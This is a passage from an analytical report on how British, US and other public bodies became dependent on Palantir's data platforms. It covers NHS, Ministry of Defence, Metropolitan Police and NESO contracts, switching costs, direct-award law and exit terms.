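Companies often invoke trade secrets, as SCHUFA did when it refused to reveal its weights, but under European law that claim is no longer decisive. Under the Austrian ruling, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This allows an independent body to examine the formula without revealing it to the company's rivals. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that always put the trade secret first.

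Even a reviewer with official standing may lack the means to check what an agency tells her. In 2026 NHS England admitted that its data protection assessment for the federated data platform had wrongly described who could see patient information. Some Palantir staff could view identifiable records in one part of the platform, which NHS England said was technically necessary. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, replied that her office was "not in a position to independently verify that assessment", according to an article from The Register that SoylentNews republished. To check such a claim, a reviewer needs engineers and access to the system as well as a legal role.

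Outsiders sometimes can't get even basic documents. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), a public notice of 17 December, shows that the ministry awarded Palantir a £240 million contract without competition. It says the software supports "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". The contract itself would show more, such as who may inspect the system and which records the supplier must keep.

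Amin (2026) reports in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that British law requires departments to publish such a contract within 90 days or state publicly that they are withholding it for security or commercial reasons. If the Ministry of Defence signed on the earliest date in its notice, 30 December, the deadline was 30 March 2026. The ministry instead wrote that a redacted copy was available on request, which the law does not allow as an alternative. An official told Amin that there was no particular reason for the delay and called it an "admin error". The ministry then promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but had not done so by 12 November.

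That explanation may well be true. Amin also cites Transparency International's finding that three in ten contracts under the new law remain unpublished, so the failure is common and need not be a plan to protect Palantir. But if officials were not holding the contract back for security, the ministry can't use security, its best defence, to justify the months of silence. In 2022 the ministry did release a £10 million Palantir contract, with large parts blacked out, as Bloomberg News' *Palantir Deepens Relationship With U.K. Ministry of Defence* (2022) reported.

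The Financial Times found that Britain's Ministry of Defence paid Palantir £282 million in the ten years to March 2026, while its published contracts for that period totalled £95.9 million. Delo.ua's *Минобороны Британии тайно заплатило компании Palantir на $240 млн больше официальных отчетов*, a Ukrainian news report on the investigation, adds that the payments were spread over more than a dozen spreadsheets. The ministry withheld at least one contract on national-security grounds, which explains part of the £186 million difference, though outsiders don't know how much. The ministry says that all the spending appears in official records, which is consistent with the newspaper's finding because the reporters worked from those records. But an MP who read only the published contracts would have seen about a third of the spending.

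### Checking systems that have to stay secret

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of this information. An enemy who knows which sensors feed a targeting system can avoid them, and one who knows what makes a vehicle look suspicious can disguise it. Details that seem harmless individually may reveal a weakness when combined, and data-integration platforms are good at combining them. The Dutch state made a milder version of this argument about fraudsters.

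The argument is strong for live data, thresholds and lists of sources. It is much weaker for the price, the supplier's duties, the number of overrides or the share of recommendations that turned out to be wrong. An enemy learns little from hearing that reviewers found three errors in 300 cases. For the details that do need protection, a government can restrict who sees them without excluding every outsider:

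- A security-cleared inspector can examine the full records and publish only totals and recommendations.
- A court can read secret evidence in a closed hearing, although the person affected then can't answer it properly.
- An outside laboratory can review the source code, as Fraunhofer did for Bavaria. This may uncover hidden access, but it can't show whether the data are current or the threshold sensible.
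- An agency can publish old records once the operation is over and the sources have changed.

Inspection by people with security clearance is the most promising of these for systems in daily use, and it has precedents. In Britain, inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, examine how the intelligence agencies and police use surveillance powers, and the commissioner publishes an annual report. The inspectors' remit does not extend to targeting software or to risk scores in general.

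Inspectors of this kind can fail too. They may come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, and the public has to take their word for what they saw. Some protections are fairly easy to set up. Inspectors should report to parliament or a court rather than the ministry that runs the system, choose their own cases, and be free to publish how many errors they find, even when they can't describe them. They also need access to the system's records. After the strike in Minab, a cleared inspector with access to the target database could have counted how many other entries relied on evidence several years old and published that number without naming any site.

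## From trial project to permanent system

Inspectors and auditors mostly examine systems that are already running. By then, an agency has often made the decisions that determine whether it can stop using the system, possibly during a trial that seemed too small to need much scrutiny.

### How a trial grows

Suppose the benefits office that handles Jana Novak's claim has a backlog of 3,000 unchecked claims, and a supplier offers its platform free for three months. The city gets working software in days and avoids a tender that could take a year. But with no rival product running beside it, managers will judge the software against their old spreadsheets.

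The supplier then sends engineers to work in the office, a role Palantir calls "forward-deployed engineer". They connect the register of residents to the parking permits, write the matching rules and sit with caseworkers to find out what they need. This gives the city skills it has struggled to hire. The engineers also learn which columns in the parking database are unreliable and why. Unless the city's own staff work beside them and write this down, only the supplier will know how to run or rebuild the system.

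Other departments soon ask to join. Suppose each database takes six weeks to connect and the benefits office needed eight, for a total of 48 weeks. The housing department needs seven of the same databases and one new one, so its tool takes only six more weeks to connect. Sharing the existing connections saves 42 weeks, which a rival without them can't match. But the city can no longer end the trial by letting one small contract lapse, because two departments now rely on the system.

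Finally, the city signs a contract for the whole organisation. The city gets one price list and one set of security rules, but its departments can no longer easily choose different products. It also has less bargaining power, because the supplier knows how much work would stop if the talks failed. Each decision may have been reasonable at the time. The manager who accepted the free trial was dealing with a backlog, and the one who signs the large contract is comparing a working product with one that hasn't been built yet.

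Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in July 2025 that Palantir often sets up the software and trains the first users itself, but wants to sell licences rather than labour. In the NHS, he said, partner companies now do most of the training, and health service staff fully run many parts of the data model. Martin Wrigley, an MP who has designed such systems for 40 years, doubted that NHS employees would ever take over the analysis built on the combined data. NHS England could help settle this by publishing how many changes to the platform its own staff and the suppliers each make.

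### The NHS contracts, from £1 to £330 million

Palantir had shown its software to NHS leaders before the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) describes a demonstration in San Francisco on 14 January 2020, attended by five NHS experts and about ten people from Palantir. Mosley told the MPs that in February Downing Street invited technology companies to say how they could help with Covid. Palantir offered to combine the health service's data for free. He said the government paid £1 because the company had to be on a payment system before the contract could start.

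The NHS got a national picture of the epidemic within weeks. It also told the public that the data would be used only for Covid and that it would destroy or return them after the emergency, according to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*. A timeline in *BREAKTHROUGH*, by Foxglove, the campaign group that worked with openDemocracy, shows that the government published the contracts on 5 June 2020, two months after campaigners first asked for them and hours before openDemocracy was due to sue. Palantir's next contract began a week later, which left little time for public debate about whether to continue.

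The table lists the contracts that followed. The monthly figures are simple averages and don't compare like with like, because the software's uses grew.

| Period | Purpose | Value | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | Emergency trial | £1 | under £1 |
| June to December 2020 | Paid trial | up to £1.5 million | £0.25 million |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | Data platform | up to £23.5 million | £1.0 million |
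| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension | about £12 million | £2.0 million |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | Transition to the new platform | £24.9 million | £2.1 million |
| From November 2023, for seven years | Federated data platform | £330 million | £3.9 million |

The notice for the paid trial, on the government register Contracts Finder (2020), promised "a full procurement" for long-term support. When the trial ended in December, the NHS instead bought two more years through a framework, a list of pre-approved suppliers from which public bodies can order. Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) reported that orders under this framework did not require a published tender. The purchase gave the NHS continuity during the second winter of the pandemic but postponed the promised competition while NHS staff built more on Palantir's software.

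openDemocracy took legal action over the two-year contract in February 2021, arguing that it reached beyond Covid to Brexit and general business planning. Computer Weekly's *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir* reports the campaigners' claim that the government promised to consult the public before extending the work beyond Covid. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir* said they had dropped a case they couldn't win. Whoever was right, the uses did widen. By June 2023 the official contract notice listed tools for "elective recovery", meaning the backlog of planned operations, alongside those for Covid.

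The replacement wasn't ready when the two years ran out. NHS England extended the contract because replacing Palantir then would have required two tenders for the same service at once, which it called "both impractical and uneconomic", according to BidStats' *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023). Procurement law at the time allowed an extension without competition if changing supplier would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs, and if the addition was worth no more than half the original contract. The original contract was worth £23.5 million, so the limit was £11.75 million, and the extension came close to it.

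The next contract, worth £24.9 million, was for a "safe transition and exit" from Palantir's Foundry to the new platform's supplier, which NHS England had not yet chosen (Contracts Finder, 2023). In November 2023 it chose a group led by Palantir. According to NHS England, the other members were Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS, and the new platform's funding was meant to cover up to 240 organisations.

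Palantir's earlier work gave it an advantage in the competition, though this doesn't prove that the competition was unfair. Hospitals were using the tools, so NHS England would have needed a handover contract whoever won, and three years of working software is a legitimate reason to choose a supplier. But a rival had to persuade NHS England to accept the risk of moving the tools to another company's system, whereas Palantir would move them from one of its own systems to another. Over those three years Palantir had also received contracts worth up to £62 million and learned how the health service's data worked, experience that its competitors didn't have when they bid.

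The government again described a renewal as temporary in November 2026, when it extended the platform contract until 2029. The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination", according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir's NHS contract until 2029*.

### The Metropolitan Police and the £50 million contract

London's Metropolitan Police had tried several times to combine its scattered staff records so that it could find officers guilty of misconduct. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a public letter, the force's deputy commissioner admits that those attempts failed (Jukes, 2026). On the recommendation of two other police forces and NHS England, the Met bought a three-month trial from Palantir and then extended it by three months. Martha Dark, a campaigner at Foxglove, gives the price as less than £500,000 in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose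 the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (2026).

The Met needs approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) to spend more than £500,000, so a trial below that sum can start without the mayor's office assessing the supplier. This makes a cheap trial much easier to start than an expensive one, though there is no evidence that the Met or Palantir chose the price for this reason.

Jukes credits the trial with exposing fraud, sexual misconduct and undeclared relationships. It also found 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation", though he doesn't say how many turned out to be either. The quick results encouraged the Met to set ambitious requirements for a much larger system, Unified Operational Analytics, which would analyse intelligence in criminal investigations. The Met then did a desk exercise to compare the suppliers on a procurement framework and found one, Palantir,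 that met the requirements.

A trial can narrow a later competition without anybody breaking a rule, because officers who have spent six months with one product will probably ask for what it does well. Jukes wanted rapid delivery, engineers based in Britain and secure British data centres, and he said newer American entrants were not yet mature enough there. These are sensible requirements for police data, but they favour a company that has spent years building a British business.

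The Met's executive committee endorsed the purchasing approach on 31 March 2026. Ten days later it conditionally approved a contract with the only supplier, Palantir, for about £25 million a year over two years. On 21 May the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve it. Her office found a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules and said the force had seriously considered only Palantir, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026). The Met had also asked for permission to award the contract without first submitting its procurement strategy for approval, according to the mayor's statement in Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026).

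Jukes replied that a MOPAC representative had attended the March meeting without objecting to the plan, and that the Met had sent MOPAC its business case on 2 April. He also said the dispute was about an internal scheme of delegation, not a breach of law. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the Met told MOPAC what it intended to do but selected a supplier before MOPAC had approved the strategy.

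On competition, Jukes pointed out that the force routinely buys vehicles and energy through frameworks, whose suppliers have already competed for a place. Having a place shows that Palantir was qualified to bid, but MOPAC's objection was that nobody had tested whether its £50 million offer was the best available for this job.

According to Jukes, ten people can take eight hours to search 50 intelligence reports for about 50 names, and the software would let one person do it in an hour. He forecast savings of £75.5 million over two years against costs of about £50 million, so the system would have paid for itself only if at least two-thirds of those savings had materialised. According to Local Government Lawyer, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told the London Policing Board in June that the force would have to scale back its technology plans. Jukes wrote that it would now have to cut about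 500 jobs from frontline services instead of back offices. MOPAC could answer that forecast savings are a weak reason to skip a comparison that might have produced a lower price.

Palantir sued MOPAC in June and asked the High Court to order MOPAC to award the contract. It argued that objections to its "values and ethics" had unlawfully influenced the decision, and cited an April remark by the mayor's spokesperson about companies that act contrary to London's values. MOPAC's lawyer said Palantir had provided no evidence for its claims, according to HotNews.ro's Romanian report on the hearing, *Compania americană Palantir, în conflict cu primăria Londrei*.

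The parties settled on 14 October 2026, three months before the trial was due. In a joint statement quoted in CNA's *Palantir and London mayor's office settle lawsuit over UK police contract*, they said that MOPAC had not based its decision on Palantir's values and had no policy against contracting with the company. MOPAC also accepted that media reports of the spokesperson's remark could have given the wrong impression. Neither side admitted liability or paid damages, and each covered its own legal costs, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Palantir and Sadiq Khan drop legal battle over Met contract*, which republished a newspaper report. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* reports a cost to taxpayers of up to £3.3 million.

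Palantir's lobbyist Tom Watson presented the settlement as a correction by the mayor, while Brommersma and Cadwalladr cite a description of it as a small but significant victory for the mayor's office. Palantir did not get the contract, and MOPAC publicly agreed to treat the company like any other bidder in a new competition. The settlement left open whether the refusal was lawful, because no court ruled on it.

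In the meantime, Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reports that MOPAC let the Met keep the trial system for another 12 months so that it wouldn't lose its tool for finding misconduct. The three-month trial will have lasted about a year and a half, even though the mayor's office blocked the contract that was supposed to follow it.

Three other forces, Cambridgeshire, Bedfordshire and Hertfordshire, went further and signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth £10.1 million, according to Clark in *Palantir adds three UK police forces to its beat with £10.1M deal*. The blogger europeanpowell writes in *One end date is not an exit* that the contract started on 9 October but the public notice appeared only on 6 November. If so, outsiders could object only after the work had begun.

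Some trials do end. Leicestershire Police bought an intelligence platform from Palantir in October 2024 for £819,000, for one year with no option to extend, according to BidStats' *NECTAR* (2024). europeanpowell reports that the five East Midlands forces involved ended the trial. The fixed end date probably made it easier to stop, because continuing would have required a new contract.

### One agreement in place of 75 contracts

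In 2025, the US Army replaced 75 separate contracts with a single $10 billion agreement with Palantir that can run for up to ten years. A single agreement reduces paperwork and lets the Army negotiate bulk discounts. But separate contracts expire at different times, and each expiry gives officials a reason to consider other products. Under the new agreement, a unit can order Palantir's software on existing terms but may have to run a new procurement to buy a rival's product.

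The Department of Homeland Security has a similar purchasing agreement with Palantir, capped at $1 billion. The department's agencies, including ICE, can place orders without negotiating a new contract each time.

These sums are ceilings, the most the customer may order under the agreement. The customer commits money when it places an order. If the Army ordered $300 million of software a year for ten years, it would spend $3 billion of the $10 billion allowed. Reports of a $10 billion sale may therefore exaggerate what Palantir will earn. The ceiling still matters because officials can expand the system up to that amount without a new agreement.

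British headline figures also combine firm and optional money, so one has to look at payments to find out what a system costs. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Met's £50 million consisted of £25.3 million for the first year and £24.8 million for an optional second year. For the NHS platform, a copy of the award notice that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) published as evidence gives only £182.2 million, for the period to February 2027. By March 2026 the government had paid more than that, £198.4 million, perhaps because the two figures treat VAT or related work differently.

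### Cheap offers and missing engineers

One explanation for this pattern is that Palantir deliberately sells its first contract cheaply. In 2023 Gareth Rhys Williams, then the British government's chief commercial officer, criticised companies that offer services for nothing or a nominal price to get a foothold, calling this "contrary to the principles of public procurement", according to Dark. She gives as examples the NHS, the Met and the housing ministry's refugee system, which was free at first and cost more than £10 million within two years.

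The Met's proposed contract was priced at about a hundred times the old one, but the larger system would have covered criminal intelligence as well as staff misconduct, so Dark overstates the case by calling the increase a mark-up. A supplier can profit from offering cheap trials even without overcharging later. Suppose a trial costs the supplier £500,000 and one in five leads to a contract that earns £10 million in profit. Five trials cost £2.5 million and on average earn £10 million. Palantir can afford four failures in a row, but a small company may run out of money after two. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee that questioned Mosley, made this objection about smaller businesses.

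Mosley rejected the accusation that Palantir had bought its way into the NHS. He said there was no time for a long procurement in March 2020, and compared a free trial to a newspaper subscription whose first few issues are free. He believed the government's own technology guidance recommends trying products before buying them. That is good advice, because buyers learn little from a demonstration about how software will handle messy records. But an agency can lose more by cancelling than a newspaper reader does, because after three months it may already have connected its databases and changed its staff's routines.

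berthub.eu's *Some notes on how we ended up with Palantir*, by the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert, offers another explanation. Hubert wants European governments to replace Palantir, but argues that writing rival software won't be enough. Governments are so attached to the company, in his view, because they lack people who can integrate their data themselves, and Palantir supplies those people along with the product.

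The Met's history supports him. The force had failed to join its staff records before it bought anything from Palantir, and its own data platform was progressing too slowly. Jukes writes that the Met's analysts need an average of three months to prepare a new set of unstructured data. Mosley gave a similar account of the NHS, which in 2020 had three central IT departments that he called dysfunctional, though he has an interest in saying so.

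A nominal price probably helps Palantir get into an agency before its rivals do, and a lack of engineers probably keeps the agency from taking over the work afterwards. If governments banned free trials but hired no engineers, they would likely come to depend on whichever supplier lent them some. The shortage can also get worse during a contract, because agency staff who never do the integration don't learn how.

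Hiring engineers isn't a simple alternative. The Met's £25 million a year would pay for 250 engineers if each cost £100,000 a year including overheads. But the force would still need software, and police pay makes it hard to recruit experienced engineers. Jukes estimated that it would be several years before the force's own system might match some of what Palantir offered.

An agency could keep more options open at the start by paying two suppliers to run the same trial on the same data, deciding beforehand what counts as success, and having its own staff build some of the connections. Two trials at £500,000 each would cost £1 million, or 2 percent of the Met's proposed contract. The NHS had no time for this in March 2020, but it might have managed it during the paid trial that summer, when it was already promising a full procurement in its own notice.

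## The cost of changing supplier

An agency that has tried only one product can still look for another when its contract comes up for renewal, but by then it has to pay for the move as well as the new software.

### What a move costs

An invented ministry pays £20 million a year for its data-integration platform, and a rival offers one of equal quality for £14 million. The ministry's engineers estimate what the change would cost:

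| Part of the move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Copying the data and checking the copies | £2 million |
| Rebuilding the ontology, rules and screens | £7 million |
| Security accreditation | £2 million |
| Retraining staff | £2 million |
| Running both platforms for six months | £7 million |
| Total | £20 million |

Copying the data costs little because computers do most of the work. Rebuilding the system costs more because engineers must first find out what the old one does, and the people who chose its settings may have left. The new system must also pass accreditation, the security examination required before it may hold sensitive data. Retraining includes the weeks in which experienced staff work slowly as they learn the new interface. While both systems run, the ministry pays both suppliers so that it can compare results and go back to the old system if the new one fails.

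The table leaves out two effects of changing supplier that are hard to value in money. First, an army whose allies use the same platform can send them a map or a target list with little extra work. If it changes platform, it may have to build and maintain software that translates between the two systems. Second, staff forget how to work without the platform. A benefits office that has used one for five years may employ nobody who has ever checked a claim by phoning the residents' register. It would then have no manual process to fall back on if the move went wrong, and its caseworkers could explain their job to a new supplier only by describing the old supplier's screens.

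The money the ministry has already spent on the old platform doesn't belong in the calculation, because the ministry can't get it back whether it stays or changes supplier.

### When leaving pays

The move pays for itself if it costs less than the savings it brings, after discounting, which means counting later money for less than money today. At a rate of 4 percent, £6 million saved a year from now is worth £5.77 million today, and £6 million saved in five years is worth £4.93 million. With a yearly saving S, a discount rate r and a horizon of n years, the move pays if its cost C satisfies

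C < S/(1+r) + S/(1+r)² + … + S/(1+r)ⁿ

The ministry's savings come to £16.7 million over three years, £21.8 million over four and £26.7 million over five. A £20 million move therefore loses money over three years but saves money over five. If a delay forces the ministry to run both platforms for a year instead of six months, the move costs £27 million, slightly more than five years of savings.

If officials look only as far as the end of the next three-year contract, the ministry could stay with its old supplier for good. Each time a contract ends, they will find that moving costs £20 million and saves £16.7 million, so they will renew. Over two contracts, moving would have saved £31.5 million, leaving the ministry more than £11 million better off after the cost of the move.

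The same formula gives the highest price the old supplier can charge before the ministry has a financial reason to leave. A £20 million move, spread over five years at 4 percent, costs about £4.5 million a year, which puts the limit at £18.5 million a year. If officials look only three years ahead, the limit rises to £21.2 million.

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces the cost of changing supplier to investments that a customer has made for one seller and would have to repeat for another. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that suppliers compete for the resulting power over customers with introductory offers and low initial prices. These early savings can make up for the higher prices customers pay later. If two companies both expect the winner of a first contract to earn an extra £4.5 million a year for five years, each should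 be willing to give up most of that in a discount on the contract, and the customer may pay about the same in total as it would if changing supplier were free.

That requires at least two companies to bid at the start and a customer who compares prices over the whole period. The NHS's £1 trial in 2020 met neither condition. Farrell and Klemperer also conclude that incompatible products more often weaken competition, and they favour policies that promote compatibility.

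### Why exporting the data leaves the logic behind

If the city exported Jana Novak's file from its platform, it would get her claim, her entry in the residents' register and the parking permit, all of which it already has in its own databases. With more work, the export could include what the platform added, such as the link between the two names, the score of 74 and the caseworker's notes. It wouldn't include a working version of the matching rule or the scoring formula, because these run as code and settings inside the supplier's software. Another supplier can reuse most of a formula that engineers wrote in a common programming language such as Python, but if the engineers set it up through the old supplier's own menus, somebody has to write it again.

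The city then has to check that the new version gives the same answers. Suppose the old system flags 300 claims and the new one flags 310, with 280 on both lists. Caseworkers have to review the 50 claims that only one system flagged, and they will find that the old system was wrong about some of them.

Ontologies are also hard to match with one another. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues, 2026) used matching software to compare 1,653 pairs of publicly available ontologies and found no shared concept in 1,006 of them. Many of these pairs cover different subjects, so little overlap is expected, but the software also found no match in 39 of 105 pairs in which both ontologies deal with cyber-security. Two models of the same agency's work would have more in common, and another matching program might find more links. Engineers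 would still have to decide, for example, whether one supplier's "household" means the same as another's.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) and Palantir disagreed in 2017 over analysis that Palantir's software had produced. BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir* describes the dispute, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The NYPD was paying Palantir $3.5 million a year as of 2015 and had decided to replace it with Cobalt, a system made from IBM products and the department's own software. In February, the department asked Palantir for a copy of the analysis and a key to translate it into Cobalt's format.

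Palantir delivered a file in May but refused to supply the key needed to translate it, arguing that this would expose its intellectual property. The police then asked the company to translate the file. In June they received a readable file, but they said it contained only the data they had originally put in.

Palantir replied that it is "an open platform" and that customers can get their data and analysis whenever they want, in a format that doesn't depend on its software. BuzzFeed News had the police's description of the file and the company's general statement, so its article doesn't establish what the file contained. The two sides may also have meant different things by "analysis". A company can export every record and link in a readable format but withhold the explanation needed to interpret them in another system.

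The New York police could still open their old cases in Palantir's software because they held a permanent licence. But detectives would then have to switch between two systems, and the department would get no upgrades to the old one and no support if it failed. Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency* reports that neither the public nor the City Council had known about the dispute, so nobody outside could ask what the contract said about leaving.

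### When the law lets an agency skip competition

British public bodies normally have to invite competing bids. The *Procurement Act 2023* lists the grounds for a direct award, a public contract given to one supplier without competition. The law firm Ashurst describes these grounds as limited in number and narrowly construed. Four of them matter most for software:

| Paragraph of Schedule 5 | What must be true |
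|---|---|
| 5 | Only one supplier has the necessary intellectual property or other exclusive rights, and there is no reasonable alternative |
| 6 | For technical reasons, only one supplier can do the job, and there is no reasonable alternative |
| 7 | The existing supplier is extending or partly replacing its own product, and a different or incompatible one would cause disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance |
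| 8 | The existing supplier won a competition within the past five years, the tender documents announced that a direct award might follow, and the agency wants something similar |

The government's *Guidance on Direct Award* (2024) interprets technical reasons fairly broadly. They can include the armed forces' need for systems that work together, or a redesign so complex that it would cause significant cost or delay to an important service. But a supplier's exclusive rights alone are not enough, because the agency must also consider whether a different product would do.

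The Act treats urgency more strictly. An agency can skip competition in an emergency only if it did not cause the urgency, so starting a tender late doesn't qualify. Paragraphs 6 and 7 contain no such condition, so an agency that bought a closed system years ago without planning how to replace it can cite the resulting difficulty as its reason for buying again. The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in January 2025, in a Czech case about tax software from IBM. It ruled that an authority can't rely on a supplier's exclusive rights if the authority is responsible for that exclusivity. The ruling doesn't bind British courts.

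British agencies must publish their reasons before they sign a contract. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that an American memo ordered defence agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not mention the justifications that such purchases require.

### Two direct awards to Palantir

*UK5* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's notice for its latest agreement with Palantir, can be compared with a notice from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the state-owned company that runs Britain's electricity system. NESO uses Palantir's Foundry for grid connection requests and for "skip rates", which measure how often the control room passes over a cheaper source of power for a more expensive one (NESO, 2026).

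| | Ministry of Defence | NESO |
|---|---|---|
| Value before VAT | £240.6 million | £17.7 million |
| Term | April 2026 to March 2029 | September 2026 to July 2027, extendable to July 2028 |
| Legal ground | Paragraphs 6 and 7 | Paragraph 6 |
| From notice to earliest signature | 13 days | 13 days |
| Competition to follow | None mentioned | Yes |

Both buyers write that another supplier would have to rebuild the system, get it through security accreditation and retrain staff. NESO also cites the work of moving its data. The ministry also cites the loss of compatibility with NATO and other allies, and disruption to current military operations.

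These costs are real, but they meet the legal tests to different degrees. The ministry says it needs continued licences and support for its Palantir software, which by definition only Palantir can provide. If it had asked for a system that analyses classified data and exchanges them with allies, other companies might have qualified. The condition that there be no reasonable alternative is meant to prevent buyers from defining a need so narrowly that only one supplier can meet it, but the ministry names no alternative that it considered.

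Paragraph 7 refers to difficulties in operation or maintenance. Losing compatibility with NATO fits that description well, since it would affect daily work for as long as the new system was in use. Retraining and rebuilding are mostly one-time costs, so a rival could argue that they don't count. The difficulties must also be disproportionate, and neither buyer puts a figure on any of them. The ministry pays about £80 million a year under the agreement. If a rival charged 30 percent less, as in the invented example, the savings over three years would be worth about £67 million today, so switching would save money if it cost less than that. Nobody outside the ministry can do the real calculation without its estimate of the cost of switching.

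Another difficulty is the size of the award, which europeanpowell, citing the news site PublicTechnology, puts at more than three times the value of the previous agreement. The risk of disruption is a stronger reason to keep paying for software the forces already use than to buy new uses without competition. The ministry's notice does not separate existing uses from new ones.

NESO writes that a change is "not possible without significant cost, resource commitment and delivery risk". This implies that a change is possible, though costly and risky, whereas paragraph 6 requires that only one supplier can do the job. The official guidance on costly redesigns and the contract's short term both support NESO's case. The yearly price is hard to work out because it is unclear whether the £17.7 million includes optional extensions, which the Act requires agencies to count when they estimate a contract's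 value. NESO pays about £9 million a year if the figure covers the whole period to July 2028, but nearly £20 million a year if it covers only the first term.

The Next Web's *Palantir gets £21m from Britain's grid operator, no competition* reports that NESO's relationship with Palantir began in March 2023, when NESO was still part of the privately owned National Grid and did not have to publish the contract. NESO plans to buy a new system that would run from July 2027 to 2032, with a possible two-year extension. By July 2027, Palantir will have run the current system for more than four years. NESO also reserves the right to extend the transition if old data structures, security or data quality cause problems. The Next Web argues that NESO already gives these same conditions as its reasons for not leaving now. The conditions and reasons overlap only in part, but both include a difficult migration,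 so the planned end date could slip.

### The case for continuity

These exceptions exist for sensible reasons. An army can't stop planning operations while its engineers rebuild a platform, and a tender that only one company can realistically win takes months of work without changing the outcome. Louis Mosley of Palantir raised a similar concern about the NHS platform. Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* quotes him as saying that using the break clause, which lets the NHS leave early, would "harm patient care". But a senior government figure quoted in the same article was "confident we could do it if we wanted to". The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* reports that ministers later concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive".

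How disruptive a change of supplier would be depends on how much hospitals use the software. The Week also cites a health department official's statement that 52 of the 139 trusts live on the platform used none of its apps. Those trusts would have little to rebuild, unlike a hospital that plans its operating lists on the platform every morning. The NHS could have planned for the two groups separately.

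An agency needs its old supplier until a new one is ready. That is a stronger reason for NESO's contract, which is meant to cover the period of a competition, than for a three-year award with no competition announced. An agency can also account for the difficulty of moving when it runs a tender, by adding its estimated switching cost to each rival's price. If the existing supplier is then the cheapest, the agency has evidence that staying is the better deal. But the added cost may deter rivals from bidding, in which case the agency will have spent money on the tender and learned little about their prices.

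### Contracts that make leaving easier

Some of these costs depend on what the customer negotiated at the start. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists the terms meant to prevent lock-in on the federated data platform. NHS England owns what it commissions, including the platform's shared ontology (the Canonical Data Model) and the tools its own staff build. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product they run on.

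Owning the ontology saves a lot of work when changing supplier. Hospitals can argue for months about when a patient counts as ready to leave, and a new supplier could use the agreed definition at once. But a discharge tool written for Foundry relies on Foundry's functions, so a new supplier would have to rewrite much of the code. According to *Palantir NHS contract*, a blog post by Stotles, a company that sells procurement data, MPs have warned that the subscription could leave the NHS with no lasting software, intellectual property or skills. NHS England's terms address the concern about intellectual property, at least for the work it commissioned, but they don't give it a platform that runs without Palantir.

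An agency without such rights can be in a much worse position. In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security gave Thales, a French company, an $11.2 million no-bid contract to maintain its fingerprint-matching software. Biometric Update's *DHS faces widening vendor lock-in risks across biometric and identity systems* reports that the department lacks the source code, documentation and rights that another company would need. Fourteen companies had responded to the department's market research, but it concluded that none could do the work independently.

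Suppliers often answer worries about lock-in by saying that their platforms are open, as Palantir did in New York. NHS England says that it can export data at any time. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS Federated Data Platform* adds that open standards will help with any exit, but the page still contains an instruction to insert the trust's name, so the wording was supplied centrally and doesn't reflect the trust's own experience. Open formats mainly make copying cheaper, and copying made up only £2 million of the invented ministry's £20 million switching cost.

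The NHS also runs a "Solution Exchange", where other companies can offer apps for the platform. This gives hospitals more choice while they stay on Foundry, but each app that depends on Foundry is another that somebody must rebuild if the NHS changes supplier. The health minister, James Frith, wants the next tender to require common standards and systems that work together, UA.News reports. That would help most if the standards also covered how apps connect to the platform.

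The EU has turned part of this into law. Its Data Act, whose main rules took effect in September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave with at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027 it may no longer charge for the switch, but it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers of basic storage and computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of more complex software must offer open interfaces and a machine-readable export, but the customer still has to rebuild the logic.

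The Act lets providers hold back trade secrets about how their service works, as long as this doesn't impede or delay the switch. A European police force in the NYPD's position could use that condition to demand a usable file. But the Act doesn't apply in Britain, doesn't cover software that an agency runs on its own servers, and exempts services built mainly for one customer from some duties, including the ban on switching charges.

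In-house engineers lower the cost of the rebuild, which export rights cannot do. NHS England says that its own staff develop and manage many of the platform's national tools. Staff who know why one hospital's admission dates are unreliable will be just as useful to the next supplier, but those who know only how to configure Foundry will need retraining. An agency should therefore make sure that its engineers learn the data and the rules as well as the product.

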